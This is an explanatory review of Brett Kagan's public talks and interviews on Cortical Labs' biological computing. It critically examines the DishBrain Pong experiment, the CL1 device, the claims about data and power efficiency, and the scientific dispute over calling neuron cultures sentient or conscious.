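# Brett Kagan's talks and interviews on biological computing and its ethics

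## Kagan, the neurons on a chip and the record of his appearances

Brett Kagan is a neuroscientist at Cortical Labs, a Melbourne start-up that builds computers around living brain cells. In 2022 he and his colleagues reported that neurons growing on a chip had learned to control the paddle in a simplified version of the arcade game Pong. Since then he has explained the result and argued for the technology in lectures, podcasts and interviews.

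Engineers have long borrowed from the brain when they design software, most famously in artificial neural networks. Kagan proposes using living neurons, grown from stem cells and joined to a computer, to process information toward a goal. He calls this approach synthetic biological intelligence (SBI). Kagan (2023) argued for it by asking "why would you model what you can harness?" in *Brain cells in an in vitro dish as an information processing device*, a seminar for the Foresight Institute, a non-profit that supports work on emerging technologies.

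Kagan has an honours degree in psychology from Bond University, a master's in neuroscience from the University of Queensland and a doctorate from the University of Melbourne on cell therapy for the newborn brain, according to *Brett Kagan*, his profile at the British charity Progress Educational Trust. The Foresight Institute also lists postdoctoral work in bioinformatics and regenerative medicine. He holds an honorary post in biochemistry and pharmacology at the University of Melbourne, according to the university's *Brett Kagan features in The Age on the future of human computing*.

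His posts at Cortical Labs are harder to establish. The Org's *Brett Kagan*, a business directory entry, lists him as chief scientific officer from September 2019. *Spotlight On* (2020), an interview by the investor Blackbird, gives him the same title and names two other people, Hon Weng Chong and Andy Kitchen, as the co-founders. The company's own page *The Team* still listed Kagan as chief scientific officer in September 2025, with Chong as chief executive, and the company listed them the same way in late January 2026.

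After that the descriptions conflict. *Discussing Actual Intelligence with Dr Brett Kagan and Jenn Leung* (Widdicombe, Kagan and Leung, 2026), a March interview for Melbourne's National Communication Museum, calls him "CEO and Chief Science Officer" in the introduction but chief scientific and chief operations officer in the closing biography. *The disembodied brain cells playing video games* (Barnes, 2026), a magazine report from later that month, used the old title, as did the host of a May podcast, *Meet the neuroscientist teaching neuron's in a dish to play video games* (2026). By 31 October, *Scientists Have Built a Robot Dog Powered by Human Brain Cells* (Nield, 2026) was calling him co-founder and chief executive. Going by the company's pages and the podcast, any change came after late January 2026, most likely between mid-May and October, but an exact date is missing. "Co-founder"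 fits badly with the 2020 interview, so "the company's early scientific lead" is a safer description.

### The Pong experiment

*In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience when embodied in a simulated game-world* (Kagan, Kitchen and colleagues, 2022) describes a prototype called DishBrain. The researchers used "sentience" to mean responsiveness to sensory impressions, which is narrower than the usual sense. They worked with mouse neurons taken directly from the cortex of embryos and human neurons grown from induced pluripotent stem cells. These stem cells are ordinary body cells, such as skin or blood cells, that a laboratory has turned back into stem cells and can then turn into neurons.

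The team placed roughly 800,000 mouse cells or about a million human cells on each chip. Kagan usually says "800,000 neurons" in his talks, a simplification because the human cultures also contained supporting cells. The mouse cultures were active enough to use after about ten days, while human cultures grown by the slower of two methods needed around eighty.

The chip was a multi-electrode array, a surface with many tiny electrodes that can record from the cells above them and stimulate them. It had about 26,000 electrodes and could record from 1,024 at a time. Hardware limits meant the team could send signals in at only eight points. They encoded the ball's position relative to the paddle by choosing which point to stimulate, and its distance by varying the pulse rate, from 4 pulses a second when the ball was at the far wall to 40 when it was at the paddle's wall.

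To read signals from the cells, the team designated areas of the chip as two "motor regions", though the cells there were the same type as everywhere else. Every ten milliseconds, the software counted the electrical spikes in both regions and moved the paddle up if one was more active and down if the other was. The team split each region and counterbalanced the parts across the chip because in a simpler layout, with activity on the left moving the paddle left, a pulse on one side might have moved the paddle in the correct direction without any learning. The software also ignored all recordings at the moment of each pulse. An earlier filter had failed to do this, and the team had come to suspect that the system was recording its own stimulation as neural activity.

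No machine-learning program interpreted the spikes. The software did scale activity in both regions toward a common target, so that a culture more active in one region would not drive the paddle into a corner.

What happened after a hit or a miss was the core of the design:

- After a hit, all eight points delivered the same brief burst, 100 pulses a second for a tenth of a second, and play went on.
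- After a miss, the points fired at random places and times for four seconds, at twice the voltage. A pause followed, and the ball set off again in a random direction.

Kagan and his colleagues based this scheme on the free energy principle, the neuroscientist Karl Friston's idea that living systems act to reduce the mismatch between what they predict and what they sense. If neurons do that, they should come to avoid activity that causes the noise.

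This arrangement is a closed loop, meaning that the cells' activity changes a world, here a simulated one, and the cells immediately receive the change as new input. Kagan says that a closed loop gives the culture "embodiment". The word is easy to misread, and at the Foresight seminar he explained that he meant only a statistical boundary between inside and outside and was not suggesting consciousness.

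The main experiment covered 399 sessions of about twenty minutes each. The team compared the first five minutes with the last fifteen, mainly by average rally length, which is the average number of hits before a miss.

| Group | What moved the paddle | Sessions | Rally length over time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human neurons | Cells receiving ball position and feedback | 138, from 11 cultures | Rose (t = 10.44) |
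| Mouse neurons | Cells receiving ball position and feedback | 101, from 9 cultures | Rose (t = 6.15) |
| Rest | Live cells receiving no signals | 42, from 20 cultures | No significant rise |
| Medium only | Readings from a chip without cells | 80, from 6 chips | No significant rise |
| Simulation | Random noise in software | 38, from 3 random seeds | No significant rise |

Both results are far beyond the usual threshold for statistical significance, but a t value depends on both the size of a change and the number of sessions. A rough conversion, which assumes a paired test and divides t by the square root of the number of sessions, gives an improvement of about 0.9 standard deviations for the human cultures and 0.6 for the mouse cultures. Those would be respectable effects in most of biology. However, they measure change within each group, and the human cultures started out significantly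 worse than the mouse cultures, the cell-free chips and the simulation, so part of their gain was recovery from a bad start. In the last fifteen minutes, both kinds of neuron had longer rallies than every control group, with the human cells slightly ahead.

The neurons played poorly in absolute terms, and Kagan has never hidden this. He said at the seminar that the human cells ended up hitting the ball "a bit more than they were missing it". He compared the culture to a "flat bumblebee", with a similar number of cells spread out in a single layer, and suggested that anyone would be impressed to see a bumblebee play as well.

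Results on other measures were mostly similar. As the session went on, both kinds of culture missed fewer opening serves and had more rallies of over three hits. The comparison with controls was less consistent. Late in the session, the human cultures had significantly more long rallies than the simulation, but not than the resting cells or the empty chips.

A second experiment, of 486 sessions, varied the feedback. Some cultures got the normal feedback, others got silence in its place, and for a third set the ball kept bouncing after a miss, with nothing to mark the error. Only the cultures with normal feedback improved over time. This is better evidence for learning than the first comparison, because all three sets received signals about the ball, which makes it hard to attribute the improvement to stimulation alone. It is weaker evidence for Friston's principle in particular, because the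 statistics of the stimulation also differed between conditions. Kagan and colleagues acknowledged this and called their conclusions tentative.

The study has limits that bear on everything Kagan later built on it. The cultures seemed to relearn the game at each session, and the team found no robust improvement from one day to the next. The experimenters did not randomise the sessions and knew which condition they were running, although they hid the labels where possible before the final analysis. The 138 sessions with human cells came from only eleven cultures, so if the tests treated each session as independent, the tiny p values overstate the strength of the evidence.

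### The CL1

DishBrain was a laboratory rig, and Kagan told the Foresight audience that its Pong environment had taken 18 months of hard development. The CL1, which Cortical Labs launched in 2025, is the company's attempt to fit the same kind of experiment into a self-contained device. It combines a chip carrying living neurons with a life-support system and software that lets users run code on the cells. In 2023, Kagan said the planned device would control temperature, gas mixture and the flow of nutrient fluid, with the fluid changed every two to four weeks. He compared DishBrain to a room-sized IBM mainframe of the 1960s and the CL1 to the Apple II.

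Cortical Labs markets the device as the first "code deployable biological computer" and takes orders online, but lists no price on its home page. Users can also access its cultures remotely through a service called Cortical Cloud. The cultures are smaller than the ones that played Pong, with about 200,000 neurons according to The Giants Shoulder, a podcast that interviewed Kagan in May 2026. On certain tasks, these do better than 800,000 neurons, according to the episode notes.

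The claim that the box makes experiments easier is one of the few product claims that Kagan's own anecdotes can illustrate. In the May 2026 podcast, he said that Sean Cole, a hackathon participant with no background in the field, had cells playing a workable version of the shooting game Doom in about a week. Kagan rightly added that this was not a rigorous scientific experiment. The story shows how quickly someone can connect a game to the cells, but not how much the cells learned.

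### The appearances and their texts

Kagan has spoken to very different audiences. In July 2023 he gave the Foresight group a data-heavy talk and then took technical questions. In StarTalk's *Synthetic Biological Intelligence with Brett Kagan*, he talked with the astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson and two co-hosts for a general audience. New Atlas' *Inventor ponders ethics of wiring human brain tissue into computers* is a long interview for a technology site. Sydney Opera House's *Why your next computer may be lab grown brain* is a short, playful interview in which he says the laboratory's incubators are called Agatha, Gertrude and Dorothy.

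| Date | Appearance | Format and audience |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | NPR and other news outlets | Interviews on the Pong paper for the general public |
| April 2023 | Dresden | Lecture |
| 20 July 2023 | Foresight Institute | Seminar with questions, for a neurotechnology group |
| 2023 | Foresight Institute, France | Panel on neurotechnology |
| Late 2023 | New Atlas | Long interview for technology readers |
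| February 2024 | Synapse | Interview |
| June 2024 | StarTalk | Popular science show, in audio and video |
| 2025 | The Age | Newspaper feature after the CL1 launch |
| 2025 | Sydney Opera House | Written interview for the public |
| February 2026 | National Communication Museum | Panel and live performance with a CL1 |
| March 2026 | Widdicombe and colleagues | Museum interview, jointly with the artist Jenn Leung |
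| March 2026 | Barnes | Quotations in a magazine report on Doom |
| 18 May 2026 | The Giants Shoulder | Podcast of 77 minutes, for listeners interested in biology |
| 31 October 2026 | Nield | Statements in a news report on a robot dog |

Two of these dates are inferred. The New Atlas interview can safely be dated to late 2023, because it discusses an ethics paper that Cortical Labs announced on 19 September in a press release, *Does a brain in a dish have moral rights?* (2023), and the interviewer refers to military funding announced "earlier this year". The Opera House interview may be older than its place in the table suggests, because it still uses the name DishBrain, which Kagan had told New Atlas the company had "already moved on from". The record is thinnest for 2022 and for the months after the CL1 launch, when most of what he said appears as short quotations in other people's articles.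 The French panel, listed among the recordings in Foresight Institute's *Brett J. Kagan*, is a minor addition.

The Foresight seminar and the May 2026 podcast have long transcripts, which are the best record of how Kagan argues when others can respond. Software produced both transcripts and made many mistakes. In the seminar transcript, "dual SMAD", the name of a method for making neurons from stem cells, seems to have become "Jules Smertz", and one of Kagan's remarks is repeated under the moderator's name. The podcast transcript has "Carl Fristen" for Karl Friston and "sales playing Doom" for cells playing Doom. It also misses some changes of speaker, so a question from the host runs on from Kagan's answer. These errors rarely hide his meaning, but they make the exact wording of quotations uncertain and can make another person's words look like his.

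The interviews in print have the opposite weakness, because editing may have changed Kagan's words. New Atlas calls its text "an edited transcript", and his answers to the museum read like written statements. In news reports, journalists quote only the sentences they choose. Hosts' introductions need particular care because they can conflict with Kagan's own account. The podcast's host says that "the same dish brain setup" went on to play Doom, but a few minutes later Kagan credits the newer CL1 and its cloud access.

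In nearly all of these appearances, Kagan also speaks for a company that has products to sell. He closed the 2023 seminar by presenting the coming CL1, and he told the podcast's host where to sign up for Cortical Cloud. This commercial interest is no reason to discount his account of the Pong experiment, because anyone can compare it with the published paper. Readers can't check his many remarks about unpublished results and future uses in the same way.

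## What he says about learning, data and power

Kagan's case for computing with neurons starts with brains, which are made of neurons and can learn, generalise and cope with unfamiliar places. He argues that neurons can therefore support general intelligence, and the open question is how to get it from them, whereas nobody yet knows whether silicon can support it. On StarTalk in 2024 he called biology's record a "ground truth" and "a very different place to start from". He drew the same contrast in the May 2026 podcast.

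At the Foresight seminar, a listener asked Kagan whether an artificial neural network could learn to copy a trained cell culture, so that the skill would remain after the cells died. He thought it possible but inefficient, because simulating even one neuron well takes enormous computing power. He has repeatedly asked why anyone would model what they can harness. He also advised against using biology for anything that must work identically every time.

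The argument is weaker than it sounds. We know that general intelligence is possible in whole brains, which evolution shaped and which develop inside bodies, but this doesn't establish that it is possible in a few hundred thousand neurons on a chip. Kagan says he does not want to build a human brain in a dish. He hopes to build circuits that do things neither silicon nor human brains can do. But the less such a circuit resembles a brain, the less we can infer about it from what brains can do. The resources needed to simulate a neuron matter only if silicon has to imitate neurons closely, and artificial neural networks have advanced a great deal without doing so.

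### Giving the cells a reason to play

Neurons in a dish have no obvious reason to hit a ball. Kagan found a reason in the free energy principle, which he explained in the May 2026 podcast with the example of reaching for a cup. Someone who knocks the cup over has predicted wrongly. They can make prediction and outcome match only by learning to expect the spill or by learning to reach better.

In Pong, the stimulation after a miss was random so that the cells could not learn to predict it. Their only remaining option was to hit the ball. Kagan compared this to a room where mistakes have consequences. A person would get used to the lights going off after every mistake. But if one mistake brought darkness, the next loud music and the next a trapdoor, the only remedy would be to stop making mistakes.

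His view of the principle has become more cautious. In 2023 he said that it drove the learning and that the experiment tested it. On StarTalk he said a negative result would also have been valuable, as evidence against a prominent theory. When the podcast's host suggested in May 2026 that Pong was some of the strongest evidence for the principle, Kagan agreed only that it was evidence for information-based drivers of behaviour. Friston, a senior author of the Pong paper, generally treats the principle as the main driver, but Kagan said he finds it more convincing as "one piece of a much broader puzzle".

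Kagan thinks complexity also matters. He had noticed that his baby daughter soon looked away from a circle but kept staring at fractals, although a circle is easier to predict. He suspects that living things seek both predictability and complexity, and that the two interact. He promised results on this soon, but the evidence he offered in the podcast was mostly anecdotal.

He also said there that the principle is very hard to falsify, and that only particular applications of it can fail. That is hard to reconcile with his 2024 remark. If the cells had failed at Pong, a defender of the principle could have blamed the choice of feedback. The newer position is easier to defend because it depends less on any single experiment.

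### Learning from little data

Kagan says that neurons need less data and less power than machine learning. He sometimes makes both claims at once, as on StarTalk, where he said his cultures would win on "the amount of power consumed and the amount of data consumed". The evidence for the data claim is much better than the evidence for the power claim.

The first is about sample efficiency, meaning how little data a system needs to reach a given level of performance. Kagan was already citing results in 2023, and the full paper, *Dynamic Network Plasticity and Sample Efficiency in Biological Neural Cultures* (Khajehnejad, Habibollahi and colleagues), appeared in August 2025. It compares the Pong cultures with three deep reinforcement learning algorithms, which train an artificial neural network by trial and error, using rewards. The Deep Q-Network (DQN) estimates how valuable each action is,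 while A2C and PPO adjust the rule for choosing actions more directly.

A culture played about 69 rallies in a twenty-minute session, so the team gave each algorithm 70. They trained 150 separate networks per algorithm and compared them with 174 sessions of human cells and 110 of mouse cells. Average rally length rose significantly in both kinds of culture but in none of the three algorithms. In the last fifteen minutes, the cultures also had longer rallies than any of the algorithms.

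Other measures were less clear-cut. In one version of the test, A2C had significantly more long rallies than the human cultures late in the session. The human cultures also started poorly, which inflates their relative improvement. When the team let the algorithms play tens of thousands of games, all three overtook the cultures.

At the Foresight seminar, Kagan said some people in machine learning had objected that reinforcement learning could already play Pong and would end up better than the cells. His answer was to cap the data. Others said the comparison was unfair to the algorithms, which had to interpret a 1,600-pixel image while the cells received simple signals at eight points. More complex input usually means more to learn before performance improves, which is known as the curse of dimensionality. The team therefore tried two simpler inputs, first the positions of the ball and paddle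 and then the ball's position alone. According to Kagan, the algorithms did even worse.

The paper's description of these inputs suggests another explanation. In the ball-and-paddle version, the algorithms received only the change in each position since the previous frame, which shows how the ball and paddle are moving but not where they are. In the ball-only version, they received the ball's position on the field but not their own paddle's, whereas the cells received the ball's position relative to the paddle. An algorithm could do badly with these inputs however well it learned, so Kagan's reply does not settle the objection. The image version is the better test because the long training runs showed that the algorithms could learn from it.

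Giving both sides the same number of samples is a fair way to test a narrow claim, that the cultures improved within about 70 rallies and these algorithms did not. That matters wherever data is slow or expensive to collect, as with a robot that cannot crash thousands of times while it learns. The comparison is not a fair test of neurons against silicon in general, because some of the gap comes from the choice of algorithm. Khajehnejad and colleagues note that DQN is known for low sample efficiency, and the software they tried based on active inference, a method derived from the free energy principle, learned faster. Matching the number of rallies also does not ensure that each side received the same number of signals within a rally.

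### How much power the cells save

On StarTalk, Kagan said that humans and other animals master new environments with "hundreds of thousands, hundreds of millions of times less power consumption" than machine learning. He did not say which machines or tasks he meant. More importantly, he was talking about animals, which keep themselves alive, while a cell culture depends on life-support equipment and electronics.

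Cortical Labs has since published measurements of that equipment in a joint study with Honda Research Institute Europe, on which Kagan is the last-named author. *Embodied Neurocomputation* (Zhou, Tanneberg and colleagues, 2026) reports a median power use of 22.7 watts for 67 CL1s recorded over two days. It cites 579 to 641 watts for a workstation with graphics processors, the chips that run most AI. The CL1 therefore uses about 25 to 28 times less power, far short of a factor of hundreds of thousands. Even this ratio is a poor measure of efficiency because, as the researchers acknowledge, nobody knows how much computing a culture does.

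Zhou and colleagues put the human brain's power use at 10 to 20 watts, less than a single CL1 draws. A CL1 with 200,000 neurons, the number Kagan gives as standard, uses about 0.11 milliwatts per neuron. A 20-watt brain with 86 billion neurons uses about 0.23 billionths of a watt per neuron, roughly 490,000 times less. The size of the cultures is uncertain. *Evaluating Encoding Strategies for Closed-Loop Classification in Biological Neural Networks* (2026), a study that used Cortical Cloud, gives about 800,000 neurons per culture, which would lower the ratio to about 120,000.

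Neurons use very little power, but the machine around them uses much more. Kagan does not expect that putting far more neurons in each box will by itself improve performance, though it could reduce the power used per neuron, since the electronics and heating need not grow in proportion.

### Doom and the size of cultures

In the May 2026 podcast, Kagan said that the company's newer, smaller cultures gave better results and were easier to control. He denied that cultures improve with size the way large language models do, pointing out that elephants have far more neurons than bees but do not navigate that much better. He argued that structure matters more, citing tests in which the arrangement of the cells strongly affected how well cultures sorted handwritten digits or Morse code signals.

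His examples support a modest version of this claim. Bees and elephants differ in so many ways that comparing them cannot show what adding neurons to a given design would do. The company also changed its hardware and methods along with the size of its cultures. To isolate the effect of size, someone would have to vary only the number of cells.

The Doom demonstration, which Kagan did not consider rigorous, does not show that the cells learned the game. Showing that would require controls like those in the Pong study, such as chips without cells and cultures without feedback.

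### From the guide dog to the robot dog

Kagan's favourite application is robotics. In 2023 he told the Foresight audience that the best aid for a person with impaired vision is often a guide dog, not a robot or an algorithm. He said robot dogs already moved well but could not find their way in unfamiliar places. He proposed combining a reliable mechanical body with biological control, and warned that this was further off than uses such as drug testing.

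In October 2026 Cortical Labs showed a robot dog that used the same division of labour. Nield reported that the neurons directed it toward a target on a simple map. *Des scientifiques ont connecté des neurones humains à un chien robot* (Coirault, 2026) describes the neurons as living in a box a few metres from the robot. Kagan called this "a simple demonstration", which seems right. Heading for a target on a map is a small part of what a guide dog does, and Nield reported no success rate.

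The Honda study offers better evidence, because it tested a similar task in simulation with controls. An agent on a six-by-six grid had to find food by following a smell. A sensor indicated whether the smell was strongest to the left, straight ahead, or to the right or behind. Software stimulated the culture at a pulse rate set by that reading. It then counted spikes in three other regions of the chip, assigned to turning left, turning right and moving forward, and chose the move whose region was most active compared with its usual level. As in Pong, the culture received regular bursts after good moves and random pulses after bad ones.

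Most of the work went into finding signals that the cells could learn from. Zhou and colleagues tested 1,296 combinations of pulse rate, strength, length and timing on 26 cultures, over about 4,000 hours. They took 64 combinations into a second stage, and 12 of those gave consistent improvement. Kagan likes to say that the only question for biology is how, and this search suggests that answering it may be laborious even for a toy problem.

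With the same number of steps, the best cultures scored 1.18 times as much as a DQN in one continuous run, and 1.25 times as much in five short runs with rests between them. The DQN needed at least four times as many runs to match their scores. This comparison is fairer than the one in Pong, because the task was simple for both and the team tried about 9,500 settings for the DQN. However, the researchers didn't test simpler software such as lookup tables. With three possible signals and three possible moves, a table of nine entries would cover the task, so a DQN is not the strongest software for comparison.

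The table gives the share of moves that matched the sensor in the five short runs. Random choice would give 33%.

| Group | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Run 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best 1% of settings | 39% | 33% | 36% | 39% | 53% |
| Best 10% of settings | 35% | 35% | 36% | 38% | 42% |
| Best 1%, with left and right swapped afterwards | 33% | 30% | 33% | 37% | 41% |
| Chips without cells | 7% | 10% | 9% | 9% | 9% |

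Much of the improvement came in the last run. Some of it remained when the researchers swapped left and right in the recordings, because the cultures had mainly learned when to go forward. The top figures are probably also partly due to luck, since the team picked the best settings by their scores in this same experiment. However, the researchers had applied settings from the first stage to different cultures and again saw learning.

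The study also allows a comparison of data and energy use on one task. With the best settings, five runs take 23 to 38 minutes, including feedback and rests. At 22.7 watts, that is 9 to 14 watt-hours. The DQN had a single hidden layer of eight units, so an ordinary laptop should train it in seconds, even with four times as many runs. If the laptop drew 50 watts for a full minute, it would still use less than one watt-hour. The cultures used data more efficiently but needed at least ten times as much energy, not counting the two months they spent maturing on the chip.

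### Where he thinks silicon falls short

Kagan acknowledges that computers are better at some things. When the podcast's host asked whether the best chess system made of neurons could beat the best chess program, he said "Probably not", because programs play almost perfectly. He thinks biology's strength lies in situations that change quickly and where information is incomplete, and he named first-person shooters as games that computers find hard. However, Khajehnejad and colleagues, including Kagan, note that deep reinforcement learning has beaten human experts at poker, where information is incomplete because players cannot see each other's cards.

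Some of his broader remarks about silicon have held up better than others. In 2023 he said that systems like ChatGPT worked only within narrow limits, and in May 2026 that trillions in investment had not produced general intelligence. By late 2026, a single general-purpose model can often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and AI has solved famous open problems in mathematics. No neuron culture has done anything comparable. People can still disagree about whether to call this AI general intelligence, but there is much less reason to doubt that silicon can achieve it than there was in 2023.

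His argument about robots is stronger. He said in the podcast that no AI-driven robot could walk into an unfamiliar house and make a cup of tea without breaking most of the cups. AI's success in software and mathematics does not refute that. But the argument is about what silicon lacks, and a culture of neurons that picks the right one of three moves about half the time is no evidence that neurons on a chip would do better at this task.

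Kagan proposes heterogeneous computing, in which different kinds of processor share the work, rather than a replacement for silicon. On StarTalk he imagined a biological unit handling real-time tasks alongside conventional chips and a quantum processor. By May 2026 he was describing a small biological data centre in Melbourne and a partner in Singapore that hoped to install a thousand units. He doubted that neurons would appear in consumer laptops soon and thought cloud services and robots were more likely. A robot with its own neurons would also have to carry and power the equipment that keeps them alive.

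## What he says about sentience, consciousness and agency

Kagan and his co-authors started a fiercer argument with the word "sentience" than he had with machine-learning researchers. The title of their 2022 Pong paper says that neurons in a dish "learn and exhibit sentience". Most people take sentience to mean the capacity to feel, so the title seemed to claim that the cells had experiences.

The paper's narrower definition only required the cultures to be "responsive to sensory impressions" through internal processes that adapt. The team also gave two requirements for sentient behaviour, neither of which mentions feeling. A system must learn how it and the world affect each other, and it must work out from its sensory input when to act and what the action will do.

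However, the word "sentience" appeared in the paper's title, but its definition was in the introduction. New Atlas defined sentience as the capability "to experience sensations or feelings", then had to add that here it referred to the cells' apparent preference for predictable stimulation. The article also noted that Cortical Labs had "clearly leaned in to the whole sentience idea" in some of its advertising.

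Outside commentators played down the result within days. In a reaction published by the Science Media Centre (2022), which gathers expert comments for journalists, Professor Tara Spires-Jones found the work scientifically important but unsurprising. She described the dishes' behaviour as simple circuit responses, not "SciFi style intelligence in a dish". A post on the sceptics' blog The NESS (2022) questioned whether the cells were really playing Pong, and called the claim of sentience far more misleading.

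### The exchange in *Neuron*

In March 2023, thirty researchers made the objection formally in *A response to claims of emergent intelligence and sentience in a dish* (Balci, Ben Hamed et al., 2023), published in the same journal as the experiment. They defended what they called a widespread negative reaction among scientists and disputed the original paper's key claim, that a single layer of neurons could organise itself to display "intelligent and sentient behavior".

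Josepine Fernow summarised the critics' case on The Ethics Blog, run by a research ethics centre at Uppsala University. The critics argued that the terms misrepresented the findings and that Kagan's team had oversold the work's relevance to medicine and society. Journalists tend to repeat what scientists write in abstracts, and the scientists then amplify it in interviews, so an exaggeration in a paper can spread widely.

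Kagan, Razi and colleagues (2023), in *Scientific communication and the semantics of sentience*, replied that their intention had been "deflationary", the opposite of hype. They had taken the word "sentient" from the literature on the free energy principle, which gives several everyday words a technical meaning. In that literature, "surprise" is a measure of how improbable an input is, a "belief" is a probability distribution, and "sentient behavior" is another name for active inference, in which a system acts to bring its input into line with its predictions. They added that comments on a public draft had led them to include a clear definition in the final version.

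This reply shows that the team defined the technical sense and did not invent it, but it is a weaker answer to the charge of misleading people. If comments on the draft prompted the definition, the team knew before publication that the word needed explaining, and they still put it in the title. The technical sense is also less separate from consciousness than "deflationary" suggests. The team cites a 2020 paper for it by Friston and two co-authors, *Sentience and the Origins of Consciousness*, so readers were not careless to connect the two ideas.

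Some of their other evidence is beside the point. They cite a count of at least 71 definitions of intelligence, which helps defend "intelligent" but not "sentient". They also report a sentiment analysis in which less than 9% of the response to their work was negative, including worries about "zombies", but people can be enthusiastic about a result because they have misunderstood it.

Balci and colleagues have the stronger argument about communication, but their objection to the word "sentient" does not refute the experiment's evidence of learning. Kagan's team made a small concession, accepting that they had left out relevant earlier work, citing lack of space. They also agreed that misunderstandings should not drive ethical debate.

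Fernow reports that in a third letter, Karen Rommelfanger, Khara Ramos and Arleen Salles warned that scientists who expect a common word to keep its technical meaning in public risk trivialising the social effects of their choice of words. They asked whether scientists can responsibly treat their peers as their only audience. Fernow also objected that it may be too early to fix a technical meaning for sentience, because neuroscientists do not yet know what they will discover about it.

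### Changing the words

Both sides wanted clearer terms, and in their reply Kagan and colleagues proposed that papers in the field include glossaries and that researchers eventually agree on standard definitions. Kagan told New Atlas later that year that discussing the technology was "almost impossible" because nobody could agree on what the words meant. He thought agreeing on language had to come first, and that this should be possible in theory, but he was less sure it would happen in practice.

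*Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, a 2025 article, avoids the word "sentience" because it can cause confusion. It cites Kagan's two papers as using the word to mean mere responsiveness, and notes that others use it for experiences that feel good or bad.

Kagan has changed some of his own terms. At the 2023 Foresight seminar, he said that "embodiment" implied no consciousness and called naming things "a minefield". He said he preferred "synthetic biological intelligence" to a term like "neural computation" partly because it was broader, and partly because some computer scientists and biologists get upset at the idea that brains compute.

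By May 2026 he had also dropped "reward" and "punishment". He told the podcast's host that he had used them as behavioural psychologists do, for anything that makes a behaviour more or less likely, whether or not it is pleasant. Too many people misunderstood, so the company now calls a signal "reinforcing" if it keeps a pattern of activity going and "plasticity inducing" if it pushes the cells to change. He had already used "reinforcing" at the seminar, where he also said that the cells might find random stimulation "aversive". "Plasticity inducing" is an improvement because it describes an effect on the cells without hinting at how they feel about it.

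He was less willing to give up "perceive". He said in the same podcast that bacteria and cells in a dish perceive to some extent, because "the most basic form of a thing is still the thing". This argument works for perception, which many people are happy to understand as detecting something and responding to it, but it is too permissive as a general rule. It would justify keeping the word "reward", which he dropped, since a behaviourist's reward is also a basic form of reward. It would also support the 2022 paper's title if responsiveness is a basic form of sentience. The two sides disagree about whether it is one or only something that sentient creatures also have.

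### Whether the cells can feel

Kagan has been much steadier on consciousness than on terminology.

| Appearance | What he said |
|---|---|
| New Atlas, late 2023 | The cells show no markers of consciousness, and it is "very unlikely" that such systems will develop it |
| StarTalk, June 2024 | Conscious cultures are unlikely in the foreseeable future, "but we don't know that" |
| Sydney Opera House, undated | There is no evidence that simple systems like DishBrain have any form of consciousness |
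| Podcast, May 2026 | There is no evidence that the cells can have an experience in anything like the usual sense |

Some of these statements are about current evidence and others are forecasts, so they do not conflict. Both kinds are less informative than they sound, because evidence of consciousness would require a marker that researchers trust, and Kagan told New Atlas that such markers still had to be found. Without one, we would expect to see no evidence whether or not the cells felt anything.

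His forecast rests mainly on complexity. On StarTalk he said the cultures were still simpler than a cockroach. That reassures only people who already believe that cockroaches feel nothing or are too simple to be conscious. He told New Atlas that he thinks animals have "a level of consciousness", but did not say which animals are too simple for it.

He also argues that a system could act intelligently without awareness. On StarTalk, he gave the example of blindsight, a condition in which damage to the visual cortex leaves people with no conscious experience of seeing. They may still catch a ball or walk around a chair, and then attribute it to luck. Once researchers understand what causes consciousness, he said, they could "build around and away from that".

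Blindsight shows that a person can use visual information without being aware of it. But that person is still conscious, with most of the brain intact, so the example does not show that a whole system can be intelligent and have no experiences. If intelligence and consciousness are separate, a culture's poor play at Pong is also no evidence that it lacks consciousness. Designing systems to avoid consciousness requires knowing what causes it, and Kagan agrees that nobody knows.

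### Criticality

Kagan has a more technical argument about criticality, a state of activity at the border between order and disorder. He compared it to water about to freeze. Some researchers had linked it to attention, fluid intelligence and being conscious. In *Critical dynamics arise during structured information presentation* (2023), Habibollahi, Kagan and colleagues looked for criticality in 14 cultures that played Pong, over 192 sessions of play and 116 of rest.

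They divided the recordings into slices of 50 milliseconds and looked for "avalanches", bursts in which activity spreads from cell to cell. They then measured how close each culture was to criticality in three ways:

- The branching ratio is the number of neurons firing in one time step divided by the number firing in the step before. At 1, activity neither dies out nor runs away.
- The deviation from criticality coefficient tests a mathematical relation. In a critical network, the probability of an avalanche of duration D falls as D^−α, and that of an avalanche of size S as S^−τ. Average size should then grow as D^β, where β = (α − 1)/(τ − 1). The coefficient is the gap between this predicted β and the one in the data, so 0 means a perfect match.
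- The shape collapse error measures how far short and long avalanches differ in shape once rescaled. It too should approach 0.

On all three measures, cultures were closer to criticality during play than at rest. When the team shuffled the timing of the recorded activity, the average deviation rose from 0.30 to 0.63, so the result depended on the order of events.

A program using only these measures could distinguish play from rest with 92.4% accuracy. That was the best of three classification methods; the simplest reached 72%, and always guessing "play" would have been right for 62% of the sessions. The 92.4% result shows that stimulated and unstimulated cultures behave very differently, but it isn't evidence of what either state feels like, if it feels like anything.

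The team also compared rest with the three feedback conditions from the Pong study:

| Condition | Sessions | Deviation (critical = 0) | Branching ratio (critical = 1) | Hits per miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rest | 209 | 2.01 | 0.914 | 0.75 |
| Normal feedback | 113 | 0.31 | 0.956 | 0.90 |
| Silence in place of feedback | 119 | 0.22 | 0.970 | 0.87 |
| No feedback, ball keeps bouncing | 95 | 0.41 | 0.960 | 0.79 |

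The cultures without feedback moved most of the way toward criticality but did not play significantly better than resting cultures. Habibollahi and colleagues concluded that structured input may be enough to bring a network near criticality, but that learning also requires feedback. They suggested that criticality may be necessary for learning but is not sufficient. The evidence that it is necessary is thin, because the strongest correlation across sessions between any of the three measures and performance was 0.24, which accounts for about 6% of the variation in performance.

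The word "structured" is also open to question, because no group received the same amount of stimulation without a pattern. The effect could come partly from stimulation of any kind.

Kagan went much further, telling New Atlas that there was "no question of a doubt" that the cells were not showing a marker of consciousness, only what happens to a complex system in a structured environment. But the study did not test for consciousness. Someone who believed that criticality marks consciousness could conclude from the same data that the cells were conscious during play. To infer that criticality is a bad marker, we have to assume that the cells were not conscious.

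The comparison with animal groups supports his view better. Bird flocks and insect swarms also show critical patterns, and hardly anyone thinks a flock has experiences of its own. If flocks don't, criticality isn't sufficient for consciousness. It could still be necessary, in which case the cultures would have met one of the conditions while playing.

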